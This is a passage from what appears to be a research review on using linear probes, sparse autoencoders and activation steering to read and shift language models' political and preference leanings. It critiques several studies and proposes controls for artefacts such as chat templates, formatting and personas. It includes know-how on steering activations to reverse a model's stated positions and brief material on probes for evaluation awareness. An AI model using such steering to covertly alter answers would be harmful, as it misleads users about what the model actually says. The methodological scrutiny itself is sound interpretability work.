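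Pradhan and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may partly track the model's general assistant persona. For instance, the model might adopt a more careful, corrective tone when a user voices an unwelcome view, and the probe could be detecting that tone.

Such a signal is easy to produce. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, found that the chat template, the standard formatting around a conversation, makes models add the disclaimer that they are "just an AI" more often. The pattern held in eight models, and in three of them a single direction controlled it. In Pradhan's prompts, a tone that varied with the user's stance could have separated agreement from disagreement, though the template did not, since both kinds of prompt were ordinary chats.

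Even if a probe tracks preferences, they may be those of whichever persona is active. Gilg and colleagues' probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones by 4.52 points when Gemma acted as its usual assistant. When Gemma was told to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks higher by 1.15 points. A probe trained on a text encoder still scored the harmless tasks higher, so the words in the conversation alone don't explain the change. Ministral's probe may likewise find the side a helpful assistant would take, since the system prompt throughout was "You are a helpful assistant".

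### Steering against the model's side

To find out whether the signal affects answers, Pradhan and colleagues steered the three open models. At two layers per model, they subtracted the average activation for "disagree" prompts from the average for "agree" prompts. They then pushed the activations along this direction at every token, in the prompt and in the reply. The push was

−y × k × Δ

where y is +1 if the model agrees with the user's stance and −1 if it disagrees, Δ is the distance between the two averages, and k is the dose. The minus sign means that the push always goes against the model's own side. If the user and the model disagree, the push moves the activations towards agreement.

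The full dose was k = 3 and the half dose k = 1.5, both large pushes. Suppose "agree" prompts average 2 along the direction and "disagree" prompts average −1, so that Δ = 3. The full dose moves a typical "agree" prompt from 2 to −7, far past the "disagree" average, and even the half dose moves it to −2.5.

In the hypothetical framing, Qwen's average support for its own side fell from +1.29 to −1.76 at the full dose. Ministral's replies also reversed, but Muse's barely moved. The half dose had an intermediate effect. When the researchers steered only conversations where the user and the model disagreed, the answers on moral questions moved towards the user's view.

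Ministral's full-dose result has a serious weakness because the average excludes about half of the steered replies, which came out garbled. At the half dose, 96% of replies were kept and they moved in the same direction, which is much better evidence. Each condition also ran only once per prompt, with a shorter limit on reply length.

A random direction of equal strength changed almost nothing, apart from a small shift in Qwen the opposite way. So a large disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect.

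The second control, deleting the direction from the activations, left the replies unchanged, which is harder to interpret. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the model stores the same information in several places, as in the example above, where removing one number leaves the other intact. That would also explain why probes with different directions work across domains. But the result is equally compatible with a model that doesn't normally use this direction when it writes advice, and that responds to it only under a push several times larger than any in ordinary use. So although steering along the direction can reverse an answer, the unsteered answer may not have depended on it.

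The effects of steering also don't reveal exactly what a direction represents. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering sharply reduced a model's sycophantic agreement, while its agreement with correct factual statements stayed above 70%. Judging by behaviour alone, a reader would conclude that the steering direction was specific to sycophancy, but it overlapped almost equally with the activations for both kinds of agreement.

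#### Why advocacy didn't change

The same full-dose steering had almost no effect on advocacy. When the models had to argue against their own side, they still did so at nearly full strength. Pradhan and colleagues infer that a model computes its agreement with a stance in every framing but uses it only in some, depending on an *output policy* learned in training.

The account is plausible, but this test couldn't easily have contradicted it. A model that argues against its own pick counts as disagreeing with the request, so the push moves it towards agreement. The model was already arguing the requested side at close to 4 out of 4, so it had almost no room to argue harder. A better test would be to push the model towards disagreement and check whether its argument gets weaker.

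Qwen's result also fits the account less well than the other two. Its own influence in advocacy rose from 0.03 to 0.50 under steering, while Ministral's and Muse's barely changed. Since only one reply in each pair was steered, that reply must have moved nearly a full point towards Qwen's own side. Steering was meant to move it the other way, so it most likely damaged the argument.

### Following the user is different from abstaining

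The best evidence that a probe can recover a side that a model's answers hide comes from Ministral. But Ministral reached a verdict in about three quarters of its policy replies, usually agreeing with the user, so its side wasn't hidden by abstention. People are most curious about the hidden positions of assistants that decline to conclude anything, as Sonnet and Muse do. Sonnet's weights are closed, so Muse was the only abstaining model that Pradhan and colleagues could probe.

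Muse was also the hardest to read. The published detection rates come from a proposed safeguard that uses the probe to flag conversations where the model disagrees with the user. In flagged conversations, the steered reply replaces the ordinary one. The last column below assumes equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing conversations.

| Model | Disagreements detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
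|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 77% | 26% | 75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70% | 19% | 79% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 51% | 34% | 60% |

An alarm for Muse is only slightly more reliable than a coin flip. These rates also come from the data used to fit the probe, so they would probably be worse on new conversations. They aren't split by domain, and the paper's text and tables don't give Muse's accuracy on policy to compare with Ministral's 0.88.

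The anchor doesn't easily explain the weak readout, because Muse's forced choices on policy were stronger than Ministral's. The probe may instead be reading Muse's activations too early. Ministral has no reasoning mode and Qwen ran with reasoning off, but Muse always writes some reasoning before it answers, even at its lowest setting. If Muse chooses a side during that reasoning, the choice comes after the end of the prompt, where the probe reads. The researcher could test this by recording the activations again after the reasoning.

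Another explanation is that Muse has no position on most of these questions until a prompt makes it choose. It would still make confident forced choices and give balanced policy advice, but "conceals a strong position" would be wrong because it would have no position to conceal while it advises. The weak steering effect is compatible with this explanation, but it would also be expected if the researchers had found a poor direction.

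The prompts limit how far these results apply to an assistant that abstains in ordinary use. Each framing used a single English template, and every prompt outside the forced choice contained a stance for the model to agree or disagree with. The probe has not been tested on a plain question, such as "Should abortion be legal?", from a user who reveals no view.

An experiment on the open models could settle part of this. A researcher could tell Ministral, in the system prompt, to give no verdict on policy, check that it complies, and run the existing probe again. If the probe still predicted its picks about 88% of the time, abstaining would not in itself make a model's side hard to read, and Muse's result would need an explanation specific to Muse. If accuracy fell towards 53%, the success with Ministral would be weak evidence that probes work on models that decline to take sides.

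## Checking for artefacts: a right-leaning score behind balanced answers

A probe can also assign a partisan leaning to a model whose answers are balanced. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam gave 84 prompts to the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam had earlier fitted a partisan direction to tweets by members of Congress, and scored the models' activations along it. The aligned model wrote balanced text, but its scores clustered around +0.169, on the Republican side of zero.

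Tam doesn't conclude that Llama is secretly conservative, although someone who saw only the scores might. Tam's reasons apply to many probe scores.

### Splitting the score

Tam used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the 0.169 consists of. It splits an activation x into a constant vector b, a sum of features and an error e. Each feature has a fixed vector dᵢ and a strength zᵢ that varies with the prompt. Because the score is a weighted sum, it splits in the same way:

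ω·x = ω·b + Σ zᵢ(ω·dᵢ) + ω·e

Here ω is the partisan direction. These are the averages over the 84 prompts:

| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.114 |
| About 34 features that push towards the Republicans | 0.232 |
| About 30 features that push towards the Democrats | −0.191 |
| Error | 0.013 |
| Total (with rounding) | 0.169 |

The features' contributions nearly cancel, leaving 0.041. The constant makes up 68% of the total and is the same for every prompt, so even a prompt about how to cook a steak starts at 0.114 on the Republican side. Training usually puts the constant near an average activation for the training text. Tam's SAE was trained on congressional tweets, so Tam interprets the 0.114 as where those tweets fall along the direction. That position could reflect the tweets' policy content, their style or the mix of parties in Congress, and the split doesn't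 separate these possibilities.

The 68% isn't enough to dismiss the score, because that figure depends on the SAE. An SAE trained on other text might have a constant that contributes only 0.02. For the same activations to get the same score, its features would then have to contribute 0.136.

A better reason is that nobody has shown that zero is the political middle. A logistic probe fits a constant that helps set the border between the two parties. The parts in the table add up to the whole score, so the score doesn't include that constant. If the border were at +0.3, a score of +0.169 would fall on the Democratic side.

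### A feature for numbered prose

Feature 32143 accounts for 79.4% of the 0.041 that remains after the features cancel. It is the largest contributor on every prompt except the one about steak. Tam looked at the tweets that activate it most, which cover subjects as different as the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the legal status of fentanyl. The tweets share a format, with numbered items, lettered sub-points, cited statistics and the tone of a formal investigation. Republicans wrote 18 of them and Democrats wrote two.

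Tam proposes that alignment teaches the model to write formal, structured answers, and that the Republican tweets happened to contain more of this kind of prose. The feature would then raise the score because of the style the model is about to write in, whatever the subject.

The 79.4% overstates how dominant the feature is, because the 0.041 is a small difference between two much larger sums. The feature contributes about 0.033, or 14% of the total push towards the Republicans. The other Republican-side features average about 0.006 each, so removing seven of them would also eliminate the 0.041.

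Tam's figures for this feature also don't quite agree. Tam states an alignment of 0.027 between the feature and the partisan direction. Multiplying that by the feature's average strength of 1.2 gives the reported contribution of about 0.03 per prompt. But in the steering experiments, adding 6 units of the feature's vector raised the score by 0.44, which implies an alignment of about 0.07 (0.44/6).

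Some of the gap may come from a difference in scale. Adding 6 units of the partisan direction should raise the score by 6, but the steering table shows a rise of 12. If every score in that table is twice what it should be, the 0.07 falls to 0.037. The rest of the gap could arise because Tam rescaled the feature's vector to length 1 for steering, and the original may have been shorter. In that case the reported 0.03 is right. If the alignment were 0.07, the feature would contribute 0.088, and the other 63 active features would lean Democratic on balance. The constant is 0.114 in either case.

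Independent evidence suggests that format can dominate a probe on this model. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on the aligned Llama 3.1 8B to tell test questions from ordinary user requests. When Devbunova had ordinary requests rewritten in a test format, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting requests in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect. If the partisan direction behaves similarly, the numbering in those tweets may matter more than their formality. *Subliminal preference transfer in LLMs* reports a similar problem with a direction that separated models trained on American preferences from models trained on British ones. That direction correlated strongly with punctuation and structure.

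A rerun of Tam's analysis might not produce feature 32143. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, SAEs trained on a model from the Llama 3 family shared only 30% of their features. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, as Tam's does, depended more on the starting weights than an older type did.

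### Comparing two models along one direction

The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 1.753 in the base model and about 0.4 in the aligned one. Tam concludes that alignment compresses the partisan signal. But that gap depends on only two of the 84 prompts in each model, so one or two extreme prompts in the base model could account for much of the difference. Comparing standard deviations would be more reliable.

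Tam also fitted the direction to the aligned model and then applied it to the base model. If the base model represents partisanship along a somewhat different direction, its scores will partly measure something else, such as sentence type, which could spread them out.

A complete mismatch is unlikely. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran the same web text through the base and chat versions of six models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 for only about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. But two activations can be similar overall and still differ along one direction. A direct check would be to run the tweets through the base model and see whether the direction still separates the parties. If the compression is real, a second direction fitted to the base model and applied to both models should also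 show it.

Formatting is a more serious worry. The chat template ends with a marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so the last token of every templated prompt is the same. Base models have no template, so the last token is usually the last word of the prompt. Galichin and colleagues, for example, read their chat model at the end of the template and their base model at a line break. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that templates also differ between model families. Llama's marker is several tokens long and Gemma's is short, so the third token from the end is a different kind of token in each.

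A shared final token could compress the scores without any change in how the model represents politics. Suppose that the last word of a prompt adds 0.6 to the score if it is "would", nothing if it is "is", and −0.5 if it is "be", and that political content adds between −0.1 and 0.1. Scores can then run from −0.6 to 0.7, a range of 1.3. If every prompt ends in the same token, only the political part still varies and the range falls to 0.2. (The numbers are invented.)

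Tam's published outputs give mixed evidence about whether the aligned model received its prompts in the template. The base model completed the prompt "Abortion access in America should be", but the aligned model began a new sentence, "A highly debated and complex issue", as an assistant might when replying to a message. The aligned model did complete the sentence when the prompt was about diversity programmes in the federal government.

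The template could also explain why the strength of feature 32143 stays between 0.9 and 1.6 across prompts on very different subjects. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an older report on a small Qwen chat model, found features that activate on the template's control tokens at the end of a request. Tam's feature might likewise respond to the template's headings and line breaks, which look a little like a structured document, rather than to the style of the coming answer.

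Running both models with and without the template would separate these effects. If the aligned model's scores spread out again without the template, the template was compressing them. If they stay within 0.4, Tam's explanation becomes much stronger. Some change is likely in any case, because *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that wrapping statements in extra text changed the direction that a truth probe learned, even when the extra text didn't ask about truth.

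### Five silent features

According to Tam, five of the SAE's features encode policy content. They activated occasionally in the base model and never in the aligned one.

The aligned model can still activate such features. Two of the five, 9036 and 19268, have the same numbers and nearly the same descriptions as features that Tam had earlier found in the aligned model, in tweets attacking the administration and tweets about voting rights. So their inactivity here is specific to these 84 prompts. An unfinished sentence like "Abortion access in America should be" doesn't attack anyone or mention voting rights, so it contains little that would activate them.

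In this kind of SAE, a silent feature may also have come close to activating. The SAE keeps the 64 strongest features for each activation and sets the others to zero, so a feature that ranks 65th counts as silent. If the aligned model adds a few strong formatting features, they could push a weak policy feature below the cutoff. The feature values before the cutoff is applied would show whether that happened.

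SAE features often work poorly on text unlike their training data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that detect whether a question can be answered. The best ones were about 80% accurate on the kind of data used to select them, compared with about 90% for a linear probe, but few did well on other data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that classifiers built from SAE features often did worse than plain logistic regression on text that had been translated or otherwise altered. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that SAEs trained on unsuitable data often pick up quirks of the dataset instead of patterns in the model. Short prompts differ from politicians' finished tweets in length, purpose and tone, so Tam's features may miss political content in the prompts.

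The aligned Llama might also represent the politics of a prompt with features that Tam didn't count as policy features. Galichin and colleagues found that, on the tokens where base and chat activations differed most, the two versions had only 10% to 50% of their active features in common, although the same SAE still reconstructed both reasonably well. They conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate.

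If both models received the prompts in the same format, none of this explains why the base model activated the five features and the aligned model didn't, so that contrast is evidence of a difference. But *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed probe is weak evidence that a property is absent, and *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a null result is informative only if the method could have detected an effect. For Tam's features, a researcher could put openly partisan tweets into the chat template and check whether the features activate. If they don't, their inactivity on the 84 prompts isn't evidence of neutrality.

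### Did alignment cut the connection?

Tam then steered both models along the partisan direction and five features, two for policy and three for style. Tam tested each direction at five strengths, from −6 to 6, on 12 prompts. In the published examples, steering changed the political slant of the base model's answers. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" when steered along the anti-Biden feature and a moral imperative when steered along the progressive feature. The aligned model described the programmes' purpose in both cases. Steering had little effect on either model's advice on cooking steak.

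Tam concludes that alignment leaves the partisan structure in place but stops it from affecting the text the model produces. If so, the aligned model's neutrality is real but fragile, because anything that restored this effect would bring the partisanship back.

Tam's earlier probe separated the two parties' tweets well in the aligned model, which is good evidence that alignment didn't erase the structure distinguishing them.

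Tam also cites the equal shift in partisan score that steering produced in both models, but this was certain to happen. The score is a weighted sum of the activation, so adding a given vector changes it by a fixed amount, even in a model that represents nothing about politics.

A bigger problem for the claim that alignment severed the connection is that Tam's earlier steering had reversed this aligned model's stances, for instance on Medicare for All. At least three differences between the experiments could explain why the text stayed balanced in the later one.

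The feature pushes moved the partisan score much less than a push along the full partisan direction. At the same strength, the anti-Biden feature moved the score by 1.46 and the full direction moved it by 12. The base model's text responded even to the weaker push, which suggests that alignment made the text less sensitive to such pushes, but not that it stopped the partisan direction from affecting the text at all.

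The experiments also measured the strength of their pushes differently. The earlier pushes were 15% to 30% of the activation's length, while the later ones had fixed lengths of 3 and 6. A push of 6 equals 30% only if the activation has a length of 20, so the strengths can't be compared without knowing the activations' typical length.

Finally, the prompts may have been formatted differently. Many of the earlier outputs read like scraped web pages, including one with an opinion writer's byline and a date and another that introduced an episode of a conservative podcast. An aligned model rarely answers a user that way, so it probably received those prompts as plain text, without the chat template. If the later prompts did use the template, the aligned model may resist political steering only when it is acting as an assistant, which would be a different finding from a severed connection.

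The choice of features may matter too. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features chosen by the text that activates them are often poor for steering, while features chosen for their effect on the output work much better. Tam identified the policy features from the tweets that activated them. Those features did shift the base model's text, but alignment may have changed which features affect the output most.

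The experiment was also small. Six directions, five strengths and 12 prompts make 360 combinations, and Tam generated 360 texts from each model, so each combination produced only one text. A base model might well call diversity programmes a joke without any steering, because many people on the internet do. Tam also didn't test random directions for comparison. This matters because Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, found that steering along a seemingly meaningful direction did statistically no better than steering along 20 random ones. The base model's replies fit the politics of Tam's pushes, which makes pure chance unlikely, but the case would be much stronger with several texts per combination and raters who didn't know which push produced each text.

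Even if all these tests supported Tam's account, the compressed scores would not reveal a partisan position behind the balanced answers. The probes of Kim and colleagues detected the slant of a politician whose statement the model was about to write. If Tam's direction also tracks the coming text, a model about to give a balanced answer should get a similar score on every political prompt, and that score would be consistent with the answer.

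### Controls for a political readout

Each of the following controls addresses a way in which a score like +0.169 can mislead.

1. Set the zero point with neutral prompts. Run several dozen nonpolitical prompts in the same format as the political ones, and report each political score as a distance from their average, in standard deviations. Suppose the neutral prompts average 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A political prompt at 0.169 is then 0.2 standard deviations to the right, which is nothing.

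2. Match the register. Write liberal and conservative versions of each training text in the same format, and include both numbered and plain prose from each side. When Devbunova mixed formats in this way, the share of reformatted requests that the probe mistook for tests fell from 94.5% to 7.2%. (The new probe may partly have learned to recognise the datasets, because its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts.) Vocabulary needs matching too. In *Assert, don't describe*, apparent effects of an author's stance disappeared once the comparison texts used the same vocabulary. Subtracting format from the activations afterwards is riskier. Sahoo and colleagues did this and saw accuracy fall from 100% to chance, but one of the things they subtracted was the source dataset, which coincided exactly with the label. The probe would have failed whatever it had learned.

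3. Train a classifier on the text alone. Counting words is enough for a start. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a set of prompts that researchers use to test whether models represent being evaluated. Word counts separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.993, so a high probe score on that set is weak evidence about the model. For Tam's direction, the researcher would train the word counter on the tweets and then score the 84 prompts with it. If it also puts them on the Republican side, their wording may be enough to explain the result.

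4. Shuffle the labels. Reassign the parties at random, fit a new direction, score the prompts, and repeat several hundred times. If many of the shuffled directions also give average scores as far from zero as 0.169, the offset says nothing about party. All of a politician's tweets should keep the same label during the shuffle, since otherwise personal style gets averaged away and the test becomes too easy to pass. *Excess Separability* recommends using shuffled labels together with the best classifier that surface differences allow. The need for this is clear from Noël's results, where directions with no meaningful content reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

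5. Train on more than one corpus and report each result separately. Noël built directions for the same concept from 36 pairs of prompt wordings. Two directions from the same pair had a cosine of 0.9995 even when they used different test items, but directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37. For politics, the corpora could include speeches, manifestos and newspaper columns as well as tweets. At least one should have Democrats writing more of the formal, numbered prose. If Tam's explanation of feature 32143 is right, its contribution to the score should then switch to the Democratic side, although the model and the prompts are exactly the same.

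## Testing whether the reading holds across prompts and personas

A political readout can pass every control for artefacts and still apply only to the prompt it came from. Before calling it the model's lean, a researcher has to check that it holds under changes that shouldn't affect it. Researchers have tested some of these changes on activations and others only on what models write.

| Change | Example | Tested on |
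|---|---|---|
| Rewording | An active sentence becomes a passive one | Answers, and activations in a few small models |
| Order | The option against abortion comes first instead of second | Answers |
| Framing | The user wants advice instead of a forced choice | Answers and activations |
| Persona | The system prompt tells the model to respond as a Republican | Answers and activations |
| Conversation length | The question comes after many messages instead of at the start | Activations, for facts and ethics but not politics |
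| Language | The question is in German | Answers |

The most encouraging result is that the agreement probe of Pradhan and colleagues worked in framings it wasn't trained on. Few researchers have looked at language. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues point out in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* that most studies of political bias cover only a few models and languages.

### Rewording, order and surrounding text

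Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, rewrote each of 239 policy statements from voting-advice applications in six ways. Four kinds of rewrite kept the meaning, and two reversed it by adding "not" or replacing a word with its opposite. Four open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families rated their agreement with each version 30 times on a scale from 1 to 7.

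The researchers counted a flip when a model took a clear side on both versions and the two sides didn't fit the meaning. The smallest Gemma flipped on 3.5% to 27.0% of pairs and the largest Qwen on 0% to 14.3%, depending on the kind of rewrite. Larger models flipped less, but they also took a clear side less often. The flip rate leaves out every pair with an unclear answer, so a model that hedged on everything would have no flips.

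In the smallest Gemma, a rewrite that kept the meaning typically moved the rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, while the ratings of two different policy statements typically differed by 2.1 to 2.3 points.

Huang and colleagues then used *activation patching* to find where in the model these shifts arise. They ran a model on the original statement, saved one layer's activation at the last token of the prompt, and copied it into a run on the rewritten statement. If the answer moves back towards the original one, that activation carries the effect of the rewrite. Patching worked best in the middle-to-late layers. It has to work in the final layer, because the model computes its next token from that activation alone. The useful finding is that it also worked in earlier layers. Many political probes use activations from the same token at similar depths, so their scores probably change with the wording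 too, although the study didn't train a probe to check.

Order is easier to handle, because a researcher can balance it for a probe just as for a forced choice. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents every pair of wrongs in both orders. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reverses the numbering of the answer scale and averages the two results, but doesn't claim that the average is more accurate than either one.

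The text around a question can also change the reading, and sometimes it should. For example, a truth probe should score a claim higher when the prompt supplies evidence for it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that truth probes do respond to context, but that context irrelevant to a claim's truth often changed the scores too.

An instruction can have a still larger effect. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares directions fitted to bare statements with directions fitted to the same statements plus an instruction to judge their correctness. For simple factual statements, the two were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. Directions fitted under differently worded instructions were closely aligned. A political probe fitted to bare text, such as tweets, may therefore use the wrong direction once the prompt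 includes an instruction.

### Political personas and judgements of truth and morality

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested whether one sentence in the system prompt can change a readout. The sentence was "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or the equivalent for a conservative Republican. For comparison, they used an empty system prompt and one that asked for a helpful AI assistant. Their main model was the aligned Llama 3.1 8B, which Tam also studied.

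They trained their probes on uncontroversial material, always with an empty system prompt:

- For truth, 4,596 pairs of statements based on Wikipedia articles. One pair describes *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a science fiction film and as a romantic comedy.
- For morality, 4,000 pairs of first-person actions, such as telling a supervisor truthfully about being sick and lying about it to skip a shift.

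They built three classifiers for each. The first was an ordinary linear probe, and the second used eight features from a sparse autoencoder. The third used only the model's activations for hand-picked words such as "accurate" and "unethical". This restriction makes the classifier less likely to have learned an accidental difference between the training sentences.

Without a persona, the truth classifiers were 94% to 99% accurate on ordinary statements not used in training, and the morality classifiers were about 99% accurate. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that the SAE truth classifier fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative one.

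Kozlowski and colleagues then applied the same classifiers to 360 contested factual claims and 300 contested actions, on topics such as election integrity, climate change, abortion and gun ownership. They expected liberals to endorse half of each set and conservatives the other half. (These expectations came from GPT-5-mini, not from a survey.)

Without a persona, the classifiers rated most of the liberal claims true and nearly all of the liberal actions acceptable. The median liberal claim had an 86% probability of being true according to the linear probe, and 68% according to the SAE classifier. The liberal persona raised these figures to 98% and 75%. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50% for all three classifiers.

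The conservative actions shifted by a similarly large amount. Their median probability of being acceptable rose from 3–21% under the liberal persona to 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the classifier. The classifiers' weights stayed the same, so the whole difference came from the activations. Conservative factual claims also scored higher under the conservative persona, but the classifiers still rated many of them as untrue. This fits what Llama wrote, since it rarely denied climate change even when told to respond as a Republican.

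The scores without a persona look like a liberal lean, but the factual claims are weak evidence for one because some are true. A probe that puts the reality of climate change on the "true" side may just be correct. The actions are better evidence, but a person can find both joining a union and owning a gun acceptable, so the actions show a lean only if liberal ones score higher than conservative ones. Llama's written answers did show this kind of difference. Without a system prompt, it tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones.

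It is also unclear what the persona changed. Kozlowski and colleagues read the activations at the last token before the answer, so the classifiers may have detected the verdict the model was about to give in character. The wording of the system prompt could also explain part of the shift. When Gilg and colleagues added an instruction to lie, the true–false scores reversed even for their text-encoder probe. Kozlowski and colleagues did not include a text-encoder control.

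The tests were repeated on seven more models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The gap between the personas was close to zero in early layers and appeared 40% to 50% of the way through the model. Only one statistically significant difference was opposite to the expected direction, for the smallest Gemma's linear probe on conservative factual claims.

### How a persona rearranges concepts

Kozlowski and colleagues argue that a persona changes how a model's concepts relate to one another. They recorded Llama's activations for 9,493 common words and built 33 axes, each from ten pairs of opposites. They then compared each word's position on the liberal–conservative axis with its position on the good–bad axis.

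| System prompt | Correlation between "liberal" and "good" |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.02 |
| Helpful assistant | 0.21 |
| Liberal persona | 0.75 |
| Conservative persona | −0.79 |

So without a persona, Llama didn't represent liberal words as better, even though the classifiers favoured liberal positions. Most common words have nothing to do with politics, which might hide an association, but the two axes themselves were also nearly unrelated. A model may therefore lean liberal on particular questions without representing the label "liberal" as good, which adds to the doubts about the ideology names that Tang and colleagues used.

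The rearrangement was similar in all eight models. For every pair of axes, Kozlowski and colleagues subtracted the alignment under the conservative persona from the alignment under the liberal one. On average, these differences correlated at 0.84 between models, and at 0.64 with the differences between two simple word-vector models, one trained on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other on conservative ones. A one-line persona therefore makes a model's concepts relate to each other somewhat as they do in partisan writing.

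The persona also changed the side effects of steering. If a researcher pushes the activations towards "hard" while the model decides whether a word is good or bad, the effect on the answer depends on how closely the two axes align, which varies with the persona. Alignments measured under the same persona predicted these side effects best, with correlations of 0.59 for the liberal persona and 0.74 for the conservative one. Alignments from the opposite persona predicted them worst, at 0.44 and 0.57. A steering result from a model without a persona may therefore not carry over to the same model playing a character.

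### Settled facts move less

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much less movement. They had models play historical figures, such as Charles Darwin in 1882, and scored false claims those figures would have believed, for instance that an aether transmits light. On their scale, ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

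A prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, but it lowered the truth scores of every kind of statement. The scores of the character's false beliefs also fell, though by less than those of other false claims. Training on in-character answers raised the scores of those beliefs by only 0.05. Training on a written description of the character's outlook, a more intensive method, raised them by 0.124.

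The largest rise, 0.28, was on claims such as denials of historical atrocities. It came from training on bad medical advice, a known way to make a model broadly misaligned, and involved no historical character.

Sturgeon and colleagues also had the models assert a false claim and then told them that many experts disagree. Llama maintained the character's beliefs 14% of the time after training on in-character answers and 62% of the time after the more intensive training.

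Their results conflict less with those of Kozlowski and colleagues than they appear to. Whether the aether exists is a settled question, and political personas barely affected the classifiers on settled questions either. The two groups also read different tokens. Sturgeon and colleagues used the end of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues used the last token before the answer, where they found that the persona had the largest effect. If this explanation is right, personas can change a readout most on contested questions, which are the questions political probes are meant for.

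### Drift over a conversation

A model can also take on a role gradually. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B using yes/no questions. For each question, they scored both answers and calculated a margin, which is the true answer's score minus the false answer's. If "no" is true and scores 2 while "yes" scores −1, the margin is 3. A negative margin means the false answer scores as more factual than the true one.

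Gemma was first told that it was "opposite day" and given two examples of reversed answers. The truth probe's margins turned negative, as did those of a similar probe for ethics. The probes may have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which is usually but not always the true or ethical one.

To rule this out for factuality, they added opposite-day examples to the training data and refitted the probe. They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced, one about an AI's consciousness and one in which an AI talks about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margins stayed positive on general questions but reversed on questions about the conversation's subject. Gemma's answers changed similarly. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy on chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%, while it still answered 95% of general questions correctly.

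In a scripted argument between two AIs, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margins swung back and forth depending on which one was speaking. Science fiction stories shifted the margins much less than conversations in which the model seemed to have taken part. The shifts were somewhat smaller in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so tests on small models may understate the problem.

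Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, none of them about party politics. A researcher could run a political version of their test by scoring the same neutral question at the start of a conversation, after twenty messages with a committed Republican, and after twenty messages about gardening. If only the Republican's messages moved the score, the user's politics would be the cause, not the length of the conversation. Törnberg and Schimmel's results for written answers make that outcome likely.

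### What stays fixed depends on what is counted

*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues) steered three open models along directions for emotions while the models answered the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. In Mistral 7B, positive emotions pushed individual policy answers to the left and negative ones to the right. Yet the ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions, so checking only the ranking would have missed these shifts.

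In the other two models, answers were locked on 89% and 95% of the statements. This could reflect firm positions, or the models might have given the same response whatever the statement, so stability this widespread is not evidence of a lean.

Hollbeck and colleagues also steered along a direction that contrasts moral reasoning from rules with reasoning from consequences. This steering shifted Mistral's moral reasoning as expected but had no such effect on either political test. A model's moral and political readouts therefore need separate stability tests.

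### Whose lean is it?

The persona results have two possible interpretations. The default assistant may have a lean that a persona overrides while the prompt lasts, much as an actor keeps their own politics while playing a senator. Or every reading may reflect the views of some character, with the helpful assistant being the character that post-training made the default and no other views underneath.

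Some results support the idea of a default lean. Many conservative claims still scored as untrue under the conservative persona. The default is also fairly steady for some preferences. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was a helpful assistant, its task preferences correlated at 0.975 with those it had without the prompt. However, the content that persists under a persona seems to be mostly factual, and a model can keep representing climate change as real without having any political leaning.

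The scripted argument about consciousness fits the other interpretation better, because a single underlying view wouldn't change with each speaker. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a single agent behind all the personas. If there were one, probes trained on different personas might be expected to pick up its preferences, but the researchers found no clear sign of this.

They did find that personas share some representations. Their probe, trained on the default assistant, predicted an evil persona's preferences with a correlation of 0.24, although those preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's own. The probe's direction seems to represent roughly what the current character favours. If political probes work the same way, their readings will differ between characters, and each reading will be correct for its character.

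With political personas, Gilg and colleagues got different results from their two models. In Qwen, the gap between the probe's scores for Democratic and Republican statements changed sign with the persona. In Gemma, the gap was large under the Democrat persona and close to zero under the Republican one. Gemma's result could mean that the model leans liberal by default and the Republican prompt only cancelled that lean, or that it imitates Republicans less convincingly than Democrats.

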